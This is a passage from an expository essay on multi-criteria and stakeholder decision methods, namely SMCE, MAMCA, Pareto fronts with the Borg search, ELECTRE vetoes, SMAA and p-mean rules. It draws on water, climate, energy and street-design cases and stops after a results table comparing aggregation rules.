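Munda (2003), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation (SMCE)*, proposes a procedure for public decisions in which people hold legitimate values that no common measure can capture. Experts from different disciplines first agree on a set of criteria, and each then scores the options on the criteria in their own field. The results go into an *impact matrix*, a table that can hold amounts of money, physical quantities and verbal ratings. The people affected also take part, for example through focus groups or citizens' juries. Munda wants them to judge the quality of the proposals, including the technical parts, and to suggest solutions the experts have not thought of.

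Munda's procedure combines more than multicriteria mapping does, because Munda looks for compromise solutions. Aggregation rules differ in which information they use from the matrix, such as how far one option beats another on a criterion or how many criteria favour it, so the analyst's choice of rule affects the ranking. The decision maker still has the whole matrix and can treat efficiency, fairness and sustainability separately.

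He tried the approach on the water supply of Palermo in Sicily, where households, farms and industry compete for water, and a reservoir also generates electricity. A team of engineers, economists and mathematicians worked for two years with the body that manages the supply. The team divided the options for a drought into those that tried to meet all demand and those that did not, and assessed them against the longest drought on record, which lasted four years. The criteria included the finances of the water and electricity companies, hygiene risks, public discomfort and the flow that river life needs.

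Munda stresses the results that concern the process. The experts had struggled to understand one another, but once they organised the problem by criteria, each could see what to contribute. He also found that showing how the effects were distributed made the study more transparent and helped the team work with the people affected. However, Munda was reporting on a study he ran. Some of the affected groups also joined only in its final step, which is late for people who are supposed to help define the problem.

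### A separate model for each group

In most multi-criteria studies, everyone has to agree on one list of criteria. *Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis*, which Cathy Macharis developed and applies with colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives each stakeholder group its own list. Huang, Lebeau and Macharis (2020) use a fictional example of city deliveries in *The Multi-Actor Multi-Criteria Analysis (MAMCA)*. Citizens judge the options by road safety and air quality, among other things, while the firms that send the goods care about cost and service.

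*Enhancing Stakeholder Participation in Urban Mobility Planning* (Keseru, Bulckaen and Macharis, 2015) describes the steps. Decision makers or experts define the options, and the analyst identifies the stakeholder groups. Each group then chooses its criteria and says how important each one is. The analyst decides how to measure each criterion, and experts assess the options. In the newer software that Huang and colleagues describe, stakeholders can also score the options themselves.

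The method uses each person's weights to compute a weighted sum of their scores, then averages these sums within each group to get the group's score. It does not combine the groups' scores. The decision maker sees a chart with every option's score from every group, much like the street table.

Huang and colleagues average the members' finished scores, but an analyst can also merge their weights earlier. Keseru and colleagues did this with a geometric mean in five transport projects. One was a tourist card for the region around Kassel in Germany, which gave hotel guests free public transport and free entry to leisure facilities. In a survey, 40 stakeholders weighted their criteria. Leisure facilities gave the most weight (0.44) to attracting more visits, while hotels gave 0.34 to longer stays. The public transport authority gave 0.51 to equity, meaning affordable transport and access for rural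 areas, and 0.26 to cost efficiency. The authority's weights came from one representative of the regional transport association, and Keseru and colleagues suspect that a transport operator would have cared more about cost. On a chart, this one official's column looks the same as the hotels' column, which averages the weights of many owners.

On 30 January 2014 the same researchers held a workshop on traffic in the centre of Leuven, Belgium. They describe it in *The multi-actor multi-criteria analysis in action for sustainable urban mobility decisions* (2016) and in a set of slides, *The use of AHP and PROMETHEE to evaluate sustainable urban mobility scenarios*. The participants compared four scenarios: business as usual, a car-free centre, a "park and walk" scheme and a smart road-charging system. According to the article, the evaluation used the preferences of 34 stakeholders; according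 to the slides, the workshop had 40 participants.

The researchers divided the stakeholders into seven groups, with 14 subgroups in total: the Flemish government, the city council, citizens, public transport users, car users, public transport operators, and retailers and employers. Participants set their weights by comparing criteria two at a time. The PROMETHEE method then compared the scenarios in pairs on each criterion and used the weights to combine the results.

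The workshop produced a chart with 28 scores, one for each scenario from each of the seven groups. A second chart broke the Flemish government's scores down into environment, traffic safety, accessibility, efficient public spending and equity, so that participants could see why the government favoured a scenario. Keseru and colleagues report that the interactive evaluation was well received, and conclude that combining the workshop with the software can improve understanding and help resolve conflicts. However, the software could handle only one set of criteria at a time, and the method needs a separate set for each group.

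The Leuven demonstration had no comparison group that worked from a combined score, so it cannot show that separate scores led to better understanding or a better choice. The researchers hoped the method would lead to a policy with common support, but they also propose improvements to the way participants look for a compromise, which suggests that seeing the seven sets of scores was not enough.

A later project in Brussels used both kinds of evaluation. LOOPER's *Brussels Living Lab Outcomes Co creation Evaluation* (2023) covers five ideas for making streets safer in the Helmet neighbourhood. The project gave each idea a single sustainability score covering its environmental, economic and social effects. An awareness campaign for children came first, closely followed by temporary installations to narrow the roads, and alternative cycling routes came last. The project used a separate multi-actor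 analysis to find out what stakeholders preferred. A council could also keep the two evaluations separate, though a sustainability score also depends on how much weight someone gives to each kind of effect.

### The analyst's choice of groups and criteria

All three methods leave the analyst considerable power over who takes part and how their views appear. Suppose the analyst for the street groups wheelchair users with the other residents. There are six residents for every wheelchair user, so the group's means are 7 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C.

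| Design | Residents and wheelchair users | Shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 9 |

A now dominates B, so the city would discard the only design that all three original groups rated at 6 or higher, without anyone computing an overall score.

Huang and colleagues' software offers partial protection because it can show how much group members' weights differ. Multicriteria mapping offers more, because the thin line for A on its chart would reach down to the wheelchair users' low scores. Coburn and colleagues also tell analysts to try several groupings, since no grouping is objectively correct. They suggest asking each potential interviewee who is missing from the list, and setting up an outside panel to oversee the project. Ideally, participants also get to comment on a draft of the findings, but none of these measures helps people whom nobody thought to invite.

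Criteria raise a similar problem. In the five transport projects, stakeholders chose their objectives from a list the researchers had compiled. They could also propose others, and the researchers then removed overlaps. Coburn and colleagues generally advise against a starting list because it may bias or constrain what participants say. Their own method gives participants less freedom over the options, because everyone must assess the same core set for the evaluations to be comparable. For a project on maize farming in Kenya, researchers used fieldwork in Sakai, a farming area with a high risk of poor harvests, to define nine strategies, some centred on maize and others on alternatives. The fieldwork gave the people affected some influence over the options, but the researchers still drew up the final list.

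Munda regards participation as necessary but not sufficient. Even when everyone takes part, someone has to decide whether all groups count equally, whether the majority should prevail and whether a minority may veto an option. He also considers economists' objection that market prices reflect the whole population while a multi-criteria study reflects the priorities of a few decision makers. He concedes this may be true when analysts consult only experts.

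These objections apply to a combined score too, because an analyst who computes one has to choose the participants, the groups and the criteria, and any bias in those choices carries over into the total. Reporting each stakeholder's evaluation in a separate column at least gives a reader a chance to notice that one is missing.

### Getting from separate evaluations to a decision

The civil servants who dismissed Stirling's map had a reasonable complaint, since a minister has to choose an option and the map, like a Pareto front, does not show which one to choose. Coburn and colleagues reply that multicriteria mapping is meant for exploring a decision, not prescribing one. Stirling adds that plural advice might save time. In his experience of setting standards for toxic substances, committees can spend hours negotiating a single interpretation when they could record their differences and the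 reasons for them.

His model is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets a single interest rate by vote but also publishes its members' recommendations and explains why they differ. The comparison supports him only in part, because the committee's members have the authority to decide and a rule for doing so, while the stakeholders in Leuven had neither. A city that wants to use separate evaluations needs to settle in advance who will make the choice.

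Conditional results can also help the council improve an option. The wheelchair user in the mapping example preferred B as long as vans did not block the crossing, a condition the council could not have learned from midpoints of 65 and 60. The council could put up bollards to keep vans off the crossing, which would make the optimistic case much more likely.

Publishing the full table lets people challenge a councillor's judgement, which supporters of a combined score argue is harder to challenge than stated weights. With the table, the wheelchair users' association can work out which weights would justify the council's choice and ask the council to defend them. It could not do so if the council published only its decision, or if the analyst merged wheelchair users with the other residents.

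## The case for showing the Pareto front

In the street example the city already has four designs, but many decisions start without a list of options. A government deciding how fast to cut carbon emissions can choose a different rate for every year of the century, and no committee could score all the combinations. A computer has to search for good options, and a combined score defines "good" before the search starts. Supporters of the Pareto front want the computer to find the undominated options and people to choose among them afterwards.

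Advocates of showing the Pareto front argue mainly that people cannot say how much of one objective they would give up for another until they know which trade-offs are possible. A town may be willing to pay for a more reliable water supply, but whether it would pay for the last half per cent of reliability depends on the cost, which the front shows.

### Computing a front

One way to compute a front is to run an ordinary optimization many times. The analyst picks one objective to maximise and turns the others into minimum requirements:

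maximise v₁(x) subject to v₂(x) ≥ c₂, …, vₙ(x) ≥ cₙ.

Each setting of the thresholds c gives at most one option. Suppose the analyst maximises the residents' score for the street. If wheelchair users must get at least 1 point, the result is A. If they must get at least 2, it is B. If shopkeepers must get at least 8, it is C. If wheelchair users must get at least 7, there is no result, because no design scores that high for them.

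When two options tie on the objective the computer is maximising, it may return one that is worse on the other objectives and therefore dominated. Adding a very small reward for those objectives prevents this. Bergup and colleagues used a correction of this kind in their study of the Bochum campus to avoid energy systems that cost more than necessary.

An analyst can also run a weighted sum with many different weights, but this can miss part of the front. Suppose two groups score three plans at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of the three dominates another. If the first group has weight w, the first plan gets 10w and the second gets 10(1 − w), and the larger of these is never below 5. The third plan always gets 4, so no weights select it, although it is the only plan that neither group scores at 0. The threshold method finds it as soon as each group must get at least 1 point. (So would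 a combined score equal to the lowest number in each row, which means the example counts against weighted sums and not against every combined score.)

Running a separate optimization for each option soon becomes slow as objectives are added. With ten thresholds for each additional objective, two objectives need 10 runs, three need 100 and six need 100,000. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) describes tracing a front by varying the weights as arguably infeasible for three or more objectives.

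Evolutionary search finds many undominated options in one run:

1. The computer creates a set of random options and predicts how each performs on every objective.
2. It discards the dominated options.
3. It makes new options by combining parts of the survivors and changing some details at random.
4. It keeps a new option if no survivor dominates it, and drops any survivor that the new option dominates.
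5. It repeats the last two steps until new options bring hardly any improvement.

Programs that search for the Pareto front don't need anyone to supply weights. Patrick Reed, an engineer at Cornell University, and his former student David Hadka developed one called Borg, which changes how it generates new options as it runs. Gaynor (2014), in *Many problems, many objectives*, compares the supercomputer version to a search party that gathers where someone has found the missing child's scarf. Reed's first attempt at a water-planning problem in Texas took months of computing time in 2007. When his group later tested Borg on the same problem, they allowed it 20 minutes.

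The result is an approximation, since the search may have missed a better option. The number of options also depends partly on the smallest difference worth keeping in each objective, which the analyst sets in Borg. A coarser setting gives a shorter list.

### Reading a front

A front for two objectives is a curve. Reed (2016) plots the cost of a Texas city's water supply, from about 9 to 13 million dollars, against its reliability, from 98 to 100 per cent. Any option above the curve costs more than necessary for its reliability, and the search found nothing below the curve. The slope at any point shows how much slightly more reliability costs, and the curve gets steeper towards 100 per cent. Reed marks two options, A and B, and answers "Depends on preference!" to the question of which is better.

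For more objectives, analysts often use parallel axes. Each objective has a vertical axis with the best value at the top, and each option is a line across all the axes. On three axes for the street, B is a flat line at 6, while A goes from 8 to 7 to 1. B dominates D, so D's line is below B's on every axis. The lines of any two options on the front must cross somewhere. Many crossings between neighbouring axes mean that those two objectives conflict, so a reader may need to reorder the axes to see conflict between objectives that are far apart.

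Singh and colleagues draw such a chart for a hypothetical town that must decide how much phosphorus to release into its lake over a century. Pollution brings economic gains, but beyond a tipping point the lake becomes eutrophic, so overloaded with nutrients that its ecosystem collapses. They gave each of five imagined stakeholder groups one objective, and the search found 399 undominated strategies. The table shows three of them, on a scale from 0 for the worst value in the range to 100 for the best.

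| Strategy | Clean water (low phosphorus) | Expected utility, whole period | Utility of present citizens | Utility of future citizens | Reliability of avoiding the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low phosphorus | 100 | 5 | 22 | 5 | 100 |
| Compromise | 59 | 62 | 72 | 78 | 100 |
| High utility | 12 | 93 | 86 | 94 | 99 |

Such scales can mislead. Singh and colleagues also computed the strategy that maximises only expected utility, and it scores 0 for reliability. But the reliability axis covers only 98 to 100 per cent, so a score of 0, at the bottom of the chart, still means 98 per cent reliability.

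The researchers then tested the strategies on 90,000 simulated futures, many with more or less natural phosphorus than first assumed. The strategy that maximised expected utility lost the lake in about a third of these futures, and the compromise lost it in 2. The high-utility strategy in the table also failed in a third of them, even though it was on the front. Being on the front therefore did not protect the lake, and the test under other assumptions exposed the weakness. Singh and colleagues also picked the compromise using an aggregation rule, which they call ad hoc, that selects the strategy whose worst result across the objectives is best.

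### What the DICE optimum concealed

In 2016 a team that overlapped with the lake study's applied the same approach to climate policy, using the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE), a simple model of the world economy and the climate. The US Environmental Protection Agency had used DICE and two other models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts usually use DICE to find the path of emission cuts that gives the highest expected utility from consumption per person, with future utility discounted. This score counts climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions only as reductions in consumption.

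The team kept expected utility as one objective and added three: the chance of keeping warming within 2°C, the expected damage from climate change, and the expected cost of cutting emissions (*abatement*). They discounted the damage and the abatement cost as well. To calculate the chance of staying within 2°C, they drew 100 values of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from a distribution with a median of about 3°C. They connected DICE to a second climate model, which they had fitted to temperature records from 1900 to 2010, and evaluated every policy under all 100 values. The objective for a policy x is

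R(x) = (1/100) Σᵢ 1[maxₜ Tᵢₜ(x) ≤ 2],

where Tᵢₜ is the warming at time t in sample i, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A sample fails if warming exceeds 2°C at any time, even briefly.

Borg found 2,914 undominated policies. Plotting their expected utility against their chance of staying within 2°C gives a curve. That chance is 0 per cent at one end, where the usual optimum lies, and 100 per cent at the other. Someone who saw only the utility score would not have learned that the recommended policy had no chance of staying within 2°C, or that there were policies in between.

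Discounting explains much of this. It makes consumption today count for more than damage decades from now, so the usual optimum raises abatement slowly. Among the policies that are best on a single objective, that optimum most resembles the one that minimises abatement cost. Waiting also removes choices. When the team took into account that governments cannot change course quickly, the highest chances of staying within 2°C and the lowest damages were already out of reach.

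The team picked two compromise policies to show what a negotiation might consider, though no actual negotiators took part. One involves more spending on abatement than the usual optimum. It greatly reduces damage and improves the chance of staying within 2°C, with what the team calls a relatively modest loss of utility.

A defender of the usual score can reply that utility already includes damage and abatement costs, so listing them in separate columns invites double counting. On this view, if warming beyond 2°C does more harm than DICE assumes, the damage formula should be corrected. The team objected that a steep penalty above 2°C would put a disputed value judgement inside a cost function, where few people would notice it. That is a good objection to publishing one optimum, but it has less force if an analyst publishes the optimum under several damage formulas and states the assumptions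 behind each.

### Merging objectives in the Lower Rio Grande Valley

The water-planning problem that took Reed months concerns a city in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in southern Texas, where irrigation uses 85 per cent of the water. The city can buy a permanent right to a share of the water flowing into a reservoir, lease water from farmers at the current month's price, or pay a fee in January to fix the price of water it may want later in the year. In *Managing Population and Drought Risks using Many-Objective Water Portfolio Planning under Uncertainty*, Kasprzyk, Reed and colleagues (2010) simulated ten years of supply under many random sequences of river flow, demand and lease prices. They used up to six objectives: cost, variability of cost, reliability, surplus water, the number of leases, and "dropped transfers" (water acquired on the market and never used).

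In *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives*, Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka (2015) used this problem to examine what happens when analysts merge such measures, commonly by weighting them in advance or grouping similar ones into a composite. They report that a few of the concerns then determine the plan in ways that nobody intended or can predict, and that the versions with fewer objectives biased the advice about risk. They attribute this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting whose relevance here is open to dispute. They also found that adding objectives can make Borg's search more effective and reliable, contrary to the usual assumption that it makes searching harder.

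Two of the plans in the 2010 study show how combining stakeholders' views into one score can go wrong. Volumes are in acre-feet, each about 1,233 cubic metres.

| | Mostly permanent rights | More use of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $11.5 million | $11.0 million |
| Surplus water | 37,000 | 21,000 |
| Dropped transfers | 600 | 54,000 |

Suppose an analyst adds surplus water and dropped transfers together as "unused water", since the city needed neither. The plan based on permanent rights has 37,600 acre-feet of unused water and the market plan has 75,000, so the first looks twice as good. When the two measures are kept in separate rows, each plan is better on one of them. Dropped transfers decide the combined comparison because they differ more between the plans, although nobody has judged them to be more important.

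Kasprzyk and colleagues then tested both plans in a single year that combined the driest conditions on record with the highest projected demand. The plan based on permanent rights ran slightly short in December. The market plan combined rights and fixed-price purchases effectively, though the city ended the year with less water than it started with. Using the merged measure would have steered the city towards the plan that did worse in a drought. Careful swing weighting could have prevented this, but only if the analyst had noticed that the two measures needed separate weights.

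Keeping the objectives separate also left some problems hidden. When Kasprzyk and colleagues required supply to stay at or above 60 per cent of demand in every simulated month, only plans with a reliability above 99.5 per cent remained. Some of the failures in the earlier plans had been critical, but the reliability figure did not distinguish them from the others.

### Energy options built from stakeholders' objectives

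The studies of the lake, the climate and the Texan city had no real stakeholders choosing from the fronts. The Bochum campus study did ask real people for their objectives and preferences, and its method of generating options differs from a search for the Pareto front. The computer first finds the cheapest energy system, with cost f\*. It then looks for systems that cost only a little more but are built differently:

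minimise Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f\*,

where xᵢ is the amount of technology i, f(x) is the cost of the system, and ε is the extra cost allowed. Bergup and colleagues used 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent for ε. Positive weights make the computer use as little of a technology as it can within the budget, and negative weights make it use as much as it can.

Bergup and colleagues used the stakeholders' objectives to choose which technologies to vary, a choice analysts usually make themselves. For nearly every objective, they formed a "driver" group of technologies that raise the measure and an "avoider" group that keep it low. Pellet boilers and a plant that burns biowaste, for instance, increase the number of lorry deliveries, so they are drivers for that measure. The computer then expanded or shrank each group, or expanded one while shrinking the other. This gave a wider range of investment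 costs, staffing needs, technical difficulty and land use on campus than varying one technology at a time. The method could not work for the diversity of energy sources, because that depends on the whole mix.

Of the 691 systems, the cheapest ranked roughly between 50th and 200th, depending on whose preferences the researchers applied. It was in the top tenth for only three of the 11 stakeholders, and no system was in the top tenth for all of them. Yet every system in anyone's top tenth used the deep geothermal plant and the waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity. The stakeholders' preferences differed on heat pumps and on boilers that burn biomethane or wood pellets. A university could start on the geothermal plant while it argued about the boilers, but it would not know this if it saw only the top-ranked system.

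These results count against choosing by cost alone. They are weaker evidence against combining the stakeholders' evaluations, since a score based on all 11 might also have put the cheapest system well down the list. Each stakeholder's ranking was itself a combined score, although most of them rejected what a plain weighted sum implies. Bergup and colleagues therefore used

V = (Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.2.

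With γ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, and a lower γ allows less compensation. With two equally weighted objectives, a system that gets 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other scores 0.5 by the weighted sum and 0.34 with γ = 0.2.

### Objectives and people missing from the axes

A Pareto front can show only the objectives in the model. Several stakeholders in Bochum said the technical reliability of the energy supply was important, but the model did not include it, so a system with spare boilers for emergencies would have looked like a waste of money. Stakeholders also suggested a heat store and waste heat from a nearby sewage works, but the researchers left both out because they lacked data on costs and performance.

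Bergup and colleagues' method keeps systems that cost up to 30 per cent more than the cheapest. This offers some protection, because one of them may happen to do well on an objective that nobody modelled, and a strict Pareto front would have eliminated it. But the stakeholders' rankings still don't account for that objective.

Measuring an objective badly can do as much harm as leaving it out. In *Rival framings* (2017), Quinn, Reed and colleagues searched for ways to run the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which supply farms, generate electricity and protect Hanoi from floods. Operators must keep water levels low in the monsoon season to leave room for floodwater, which reduces the electricity they can generate. When the researchers minimised *expected* flood damage, they found policies that produced more electricity but made catastrophic floods more likely, because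 an average gives little weight to very rare disasters. They recommend computing fronts under several definitions of each objective and checking how the options on each front perform under the other definitions. This can expose a bad measure if one of the alternatives is better.

A combined score also leaves out whatever the model omits. But a front of 2,914 policies can easily look like a complete set of choices, and readers may not think to ask what is missing.

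As the paper concedes, the DICE front also cannot address justice between people alive at the same time, because the model contains only worldwide totals. Two policies can have the same entry in the damage column even if one spreads the damage thinly and the other floods a few poor coastal regions. The search can even discard a policy that would protect those regions if another policy does slightly better on all four totals.

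The same thing can happen with the street designs. If all four cost the same and the city plots only cost and average satisfaction per user, the front consists of A alone, and the wheelchair users' score of 1 does not appear. A front shows who loses only if each group has its own axis. For climate damage, that would mean an axis for each region and far more policies to read on the front.

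## Positions in between: vetoes, ranges of weights and short lists

A combined score gives the city one street design, while the search with the DICE climate model produced 2,914 policies. Several methods fall between these extremes. They combine the evaluations enough to rule out some options, then let people choose among the rest. They differ in what they keep out of the combination: a large loss to one group, the choice of weights, or how much priority the worst-off should get.

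### Outranking and vetoes

Bernard Roy and colleagues at the French consultancy SEMA proposed the first ELECTRE method in the mid-1960s. ELECTRE methods compare options in pairs. One option *outranks* another if there are good enough grounds for treating it as at least as good as the other. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010), a survey that Roy co-wrote, describes the two tests for outranking.

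The *concordance* test is a weighted vote. The analyst adds up the weights of all the columns in which option x scores at least as well as option y,

c(x, y) = Σ wⱼ over the columns where vⱼ(x) ≥ vⱼ(y),

and the total has to reach a threshold s. A lead of one point counts as much as a lead of eight. The *veto* test concerns only the columns where x does worse. If y is ahead by more than t points in any of them, x does not outrank y, however large its share of the vote.

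Suppose the city uses the population weights (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), requires a vote of at least 0.6, and sets the veto threshold at 4 points for every group.

| Comparison | Vote in favour | Largest loss to any group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 5 | Vetoed |
| B over A | 0.1 | 2 | Too few votes |
| A over C | 0.6 | 3 | Outranks |
| A over D | 0.9 | 4 | Outranks |
| B over C | 0.7 | 3 | Outranks |
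| B over D | 1.0 | 0 | Outranks |
| D over C | 0.7 | 4 | Outranks |

A wins the vote against B easily, but wheelchair users would lose 5 points if the council chose A over B, so A cannot outrank B. B cannot outrank A either, because only wheelchair users prefer it. In ELECTRE, such a pair is *incomparable*, not tied. Tied options outrank each other, so the council could reasonably toss a coin, but the evaluations don't justify any verdict between incomparable options. C and D both lose to other designs, so the council has to choose between A and B, knowing that the wheelchair users' loss prevents a simple majority verdict for A.

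A veto can also break the circular majority that arises among A, B and C when the three groups count equally. It removes A's victory over B, so B becomes the only design that no other design outranks.

In this simple version a tiny lead can decide a column's vote. Many ELECTRE methods therefore add an indifference threshold, the largest gap that makes no difference, and a preference threshold, beyond which a gap clearly matters. An option that trails by less than the first threshold keeps the column's full vote, and one that trails by an amount between the two keeps part of it. Figueira and colleagues illustrate this with two options and four equally weighted criteria:

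| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Option 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

Option 1 has the higher average. If option 2's third score rises from 7.3 to 7.5, option 2 overtakes it, although that difference may be too small to measure. With thresholds of 1 and 2 points, the votes stay at 0.75 for option 1 and 0.9 for option 2 despite the change. A veto threshold of 3 then stops option 1 from outranking option 2, because option 1 trails by 3.1 points on the fourth criterion.

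Figueira and colleagues see ELECTRE's lack of a common scale as a strength. The weights are voting power, so they don't depend on the units in a column, and the analyst sets each veto threshold in its column's units. But a city that gives wheelchair users a veto at 4 points and shopkeepers one at 6 has still judged whose losses matter more.

The main weakness is that the result depends heavily on the veto threshold. If the city raises it from 4 points to 5, the wheelchair users' veto no longer applies and A outranks every other design. If the city lowers it to 2, the only remaining result is that B outranks D, and the council is back to the Pareto front of A, B and C. Figueira and colleagues acknowledge that weights and veto thresholds have no "true value" in the decision maker's mind. In their view, the analyst and the decision maker construct them together to explore the problem. That is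 reasonable for a manager who wants to think a choice through, but in a public dispute an official who favours A can argue for a threshold of 5.

One version, ELECTRE III, makes the veto gradual. An objection dⱼ grows from 0 at the preference threshold to 1 at the veto threshold, and the credibility of "x outranks y" is

σ(x, y) = c(x, y) × Π (1 − dⱼ) / (1 − c(x, y)),

where the product covers only the columns whose objection is greater than the concordance c(x, y). If no objection is that large, the credibility equals the concordance. Suppose the preference threshold is 2 points. With a veto threshold of 6, the wheelchair users' objection to A over B is 0.75. The concordance is 0.9, so their objection has no effect at all. As the veto threshold falls from 5.33 to 5, the credibility drops from 0.9 to 0. For a group with a small share of the vote, the gradual veto is almost as abrupt as the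 simple one.

Analysts can test how much the parameters matter by trying many values. *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method to compare hypotheses* (2020), a study of new uses for a historic building, describes a version of ELECTRE III that uses every set of weights compatible with the decision maker's stated preferences. For each pair of options, the method gives the probabilities that one is preferred, that the two are tied and that they are incomparable.

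A veto can also block change. If a new design is incomparable with the existing street, the council has no finding in favour of building it and may well leave the street as it is, even though "incomparable" is formally neutral. The wheelchair users' veto works the same way whether they make up 10 per cent of the street's users or 0.1 per cent.

Another drawback of ELECTRE methods is that they give no scores. Most of them can also reverse the order of two options when someone adds or removes a third, as Wolfert's standardised scores can. Figueira and colleagues reply that such a reversal shows that the comparison was already shaky. They also say that ELECTRE suits problems with more than five criteria, so a street problem with three groups is smaller than ideal.

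### Acceptability analysis

ELECTRE still needs one set of weights, which the groups may never agree on. *Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* doesn't. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed it for several decision makers who need not state their preferences. The analyst asks which weights would make each option the best one, and proceeds as follows:

1. A computer draws a set of weights at random from all those allowed.
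2. It calculates each option's combined score with these weights and ranks the options.
3. It repeats this many times.
4. For each option, it reports the share of draws in which the option came first, and the average of the weights that put it there (its *central weights*).

If the evaluations are uncertain, the computer draws them at random too. A *confidence factor* then gives the probability that an option comes first when its central weights apply. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001), a later version developed for group decisions, also reports how often each option comes second, third and so on.

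The street has only three groups, so the shares can be calculated exactly. If every set of weights is equally likely, the results are:

| Design | Share of weights that put it first | Central weights (residents, shopkeepers, wheelchair users) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 0.62, 0.26, 0.12 |
| B | 43% | 0.28, 0.18, 0.54 |
| C | 30% | 0.15, 0.62, 0.23 |
| D | 0% | none |

The central weights show each group which weights it would have to defend. Supporters of A can point out that its central weights are close to the groups' shares of the population. B wins under more sets of weights than any other design, but on average those sets give wheelchair users more than half the total weight.

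B wins under 43 per cent of the possible weights. This figure is not the share of the public that prefers B or the probability that B is the right choice, and it depends on treating all weights as equally likely. If the city rules that no group may be given less weight than a smaller group, A's share rises to 92 per cent, B's falls to 8 per cent and C never wins, even though the evaluations are unchanged.

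Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, try to base the probabilities of different weights on evidence instead of assuming they are equal. They ask the decision maker to compare some familiar options, find a reference set of weights that fits the answers, and assign lower probabilities to weights further from that set. This works for one decision maker, but if residents and wheelchair users give conflicting answers, someone has to decide whose comparisons to use.

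A more cautious approach needs no probabilities. As Arcidiacono and colleagues explain, one option is *necessarily* preferred to another if it does at least as well under every allowed set of weights, and *possibly* preferred if it does so under at least one. If all weights are allowed, the only necessary preference among the options for the street is for B over D. If larger groups must weigh at least as much as smaller ones, A is also necessarily preferred to D, but neither result helps the council choose between A and B.

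Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, point out that the standard method does not explicitly account for fairness. Their version gives more influence to draws whose rankings treat groups fairly. It is meant for options that themselves belong to groups, as when an employer ranks men and women for promotion. In the street example, the groups rate the options, so this correction would not protect the wheelchair users.

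### Choosing for the worst weights

A council that wants a single recommendation without settling the weights can choose the option that holds up best under the weights that suit it least. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, a recent paper in *Management Science*, develops a rule of this kind. For any weights w, let V(x, w) be the weighted sum for option x. The rule divides it by the highest weighted sum that any option reaches with the same weights, and takes the lowest value of this ratio:

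ρ(x) = min over w of [ V(x, w) / max over y of V(y, w) ].

The recommended option is the one with the highest ρ, provided that no other option dominates it.

There are infinitely many sets of weights, but nobody has to check them all. The lowest ratio always occurs when one column has all the weight, so

ρ(x) = minⱼ vⱼ(x) / bestⱼ,

where bestⱼ is the highest score in column j. B scores at least two thirds of the best score in every column of the street table. Any weighted sum of B's scores is therefore at least two thirds of the same weighted sum of the column bests, and no design can do better than that. The values of ρ are 0.67 for B, 0.56 for D, 0.50 for C and 0.17 for A.

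The paper also covers narrower sets of weights. If larger groups must get at least as much weight as smaller ones, the city needs to check only three cases: all the weight on residents, half each on residents and shopkeepers, and a third on each group. A now has the highest guarantee, 0.89, against 0.75 for B. The council no longer has to agree on exact weights, but whoever chooses which weights to allow can still decide the winner.

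The paper compares the rule with three others on five options and three criteria:

| Option | Scores | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 20, 16 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 7, 6, 32 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 60 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 22, 22, 16 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 12, 6, 36 | 0.273 |

Equal weights select option 3, despite its scores of 1 and 2. So does the regret rule, which minimises the largest gap between an option's score and the best score in a column. Options 1 and 4 tie for the highest minimum score. The relative rule selects option 5, which ties with option 2 on ρ but dominates it. The paper argues for the relative rule because it avoids choosing option 3, which nearly fails on two criteria, and because multiplying a column by ten cannot change the result.

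The example also shows that the rule needs a meaningful zero in every column, which a rating from 0 to 10 may not have. Option 5 beats options 1 and 4 by less than one percentage point. If the analyst subtracts one point from every score in the second column, option 5's guarantee falls to 0.238, and options 1 and 4 win. This subtraction cannot change which option is best for any given weights, but it does change the ratios.

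### Rules that favour the worst-off

The sets of weights above all go into weighted sums, so a large enough gain for residents can still make up for any loss to wheelchair users. The *generalized p-mean* is a family of rules that limit this to different degrees. With weights that add up to 1 and scores above zero, it is

Mₚ(x) = (w₁v₁(x)ᵖ + w₂v₂(x)ᵖ + … + wₙvₙ(x)ᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the weighted sum. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula does not work at p = 0, where the rule multiplies the scores instead, each raised to the power of its weight:

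M₀(x) = v₁(x)^w₁ × v₂(x)^w₂ × … × vₙ(x)^wₙ.

Economists call this *Nash welfare*. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score in the row. The *maximin* rule chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. The formula that Bergup and colleagues used for the Bochum energy systems also belongs to this family, with p = 0.2.

With the population weights, the four designs score as follows:

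| Design | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 6.24 | 4.59 | 1 |
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.10 | 4.80 | 4 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

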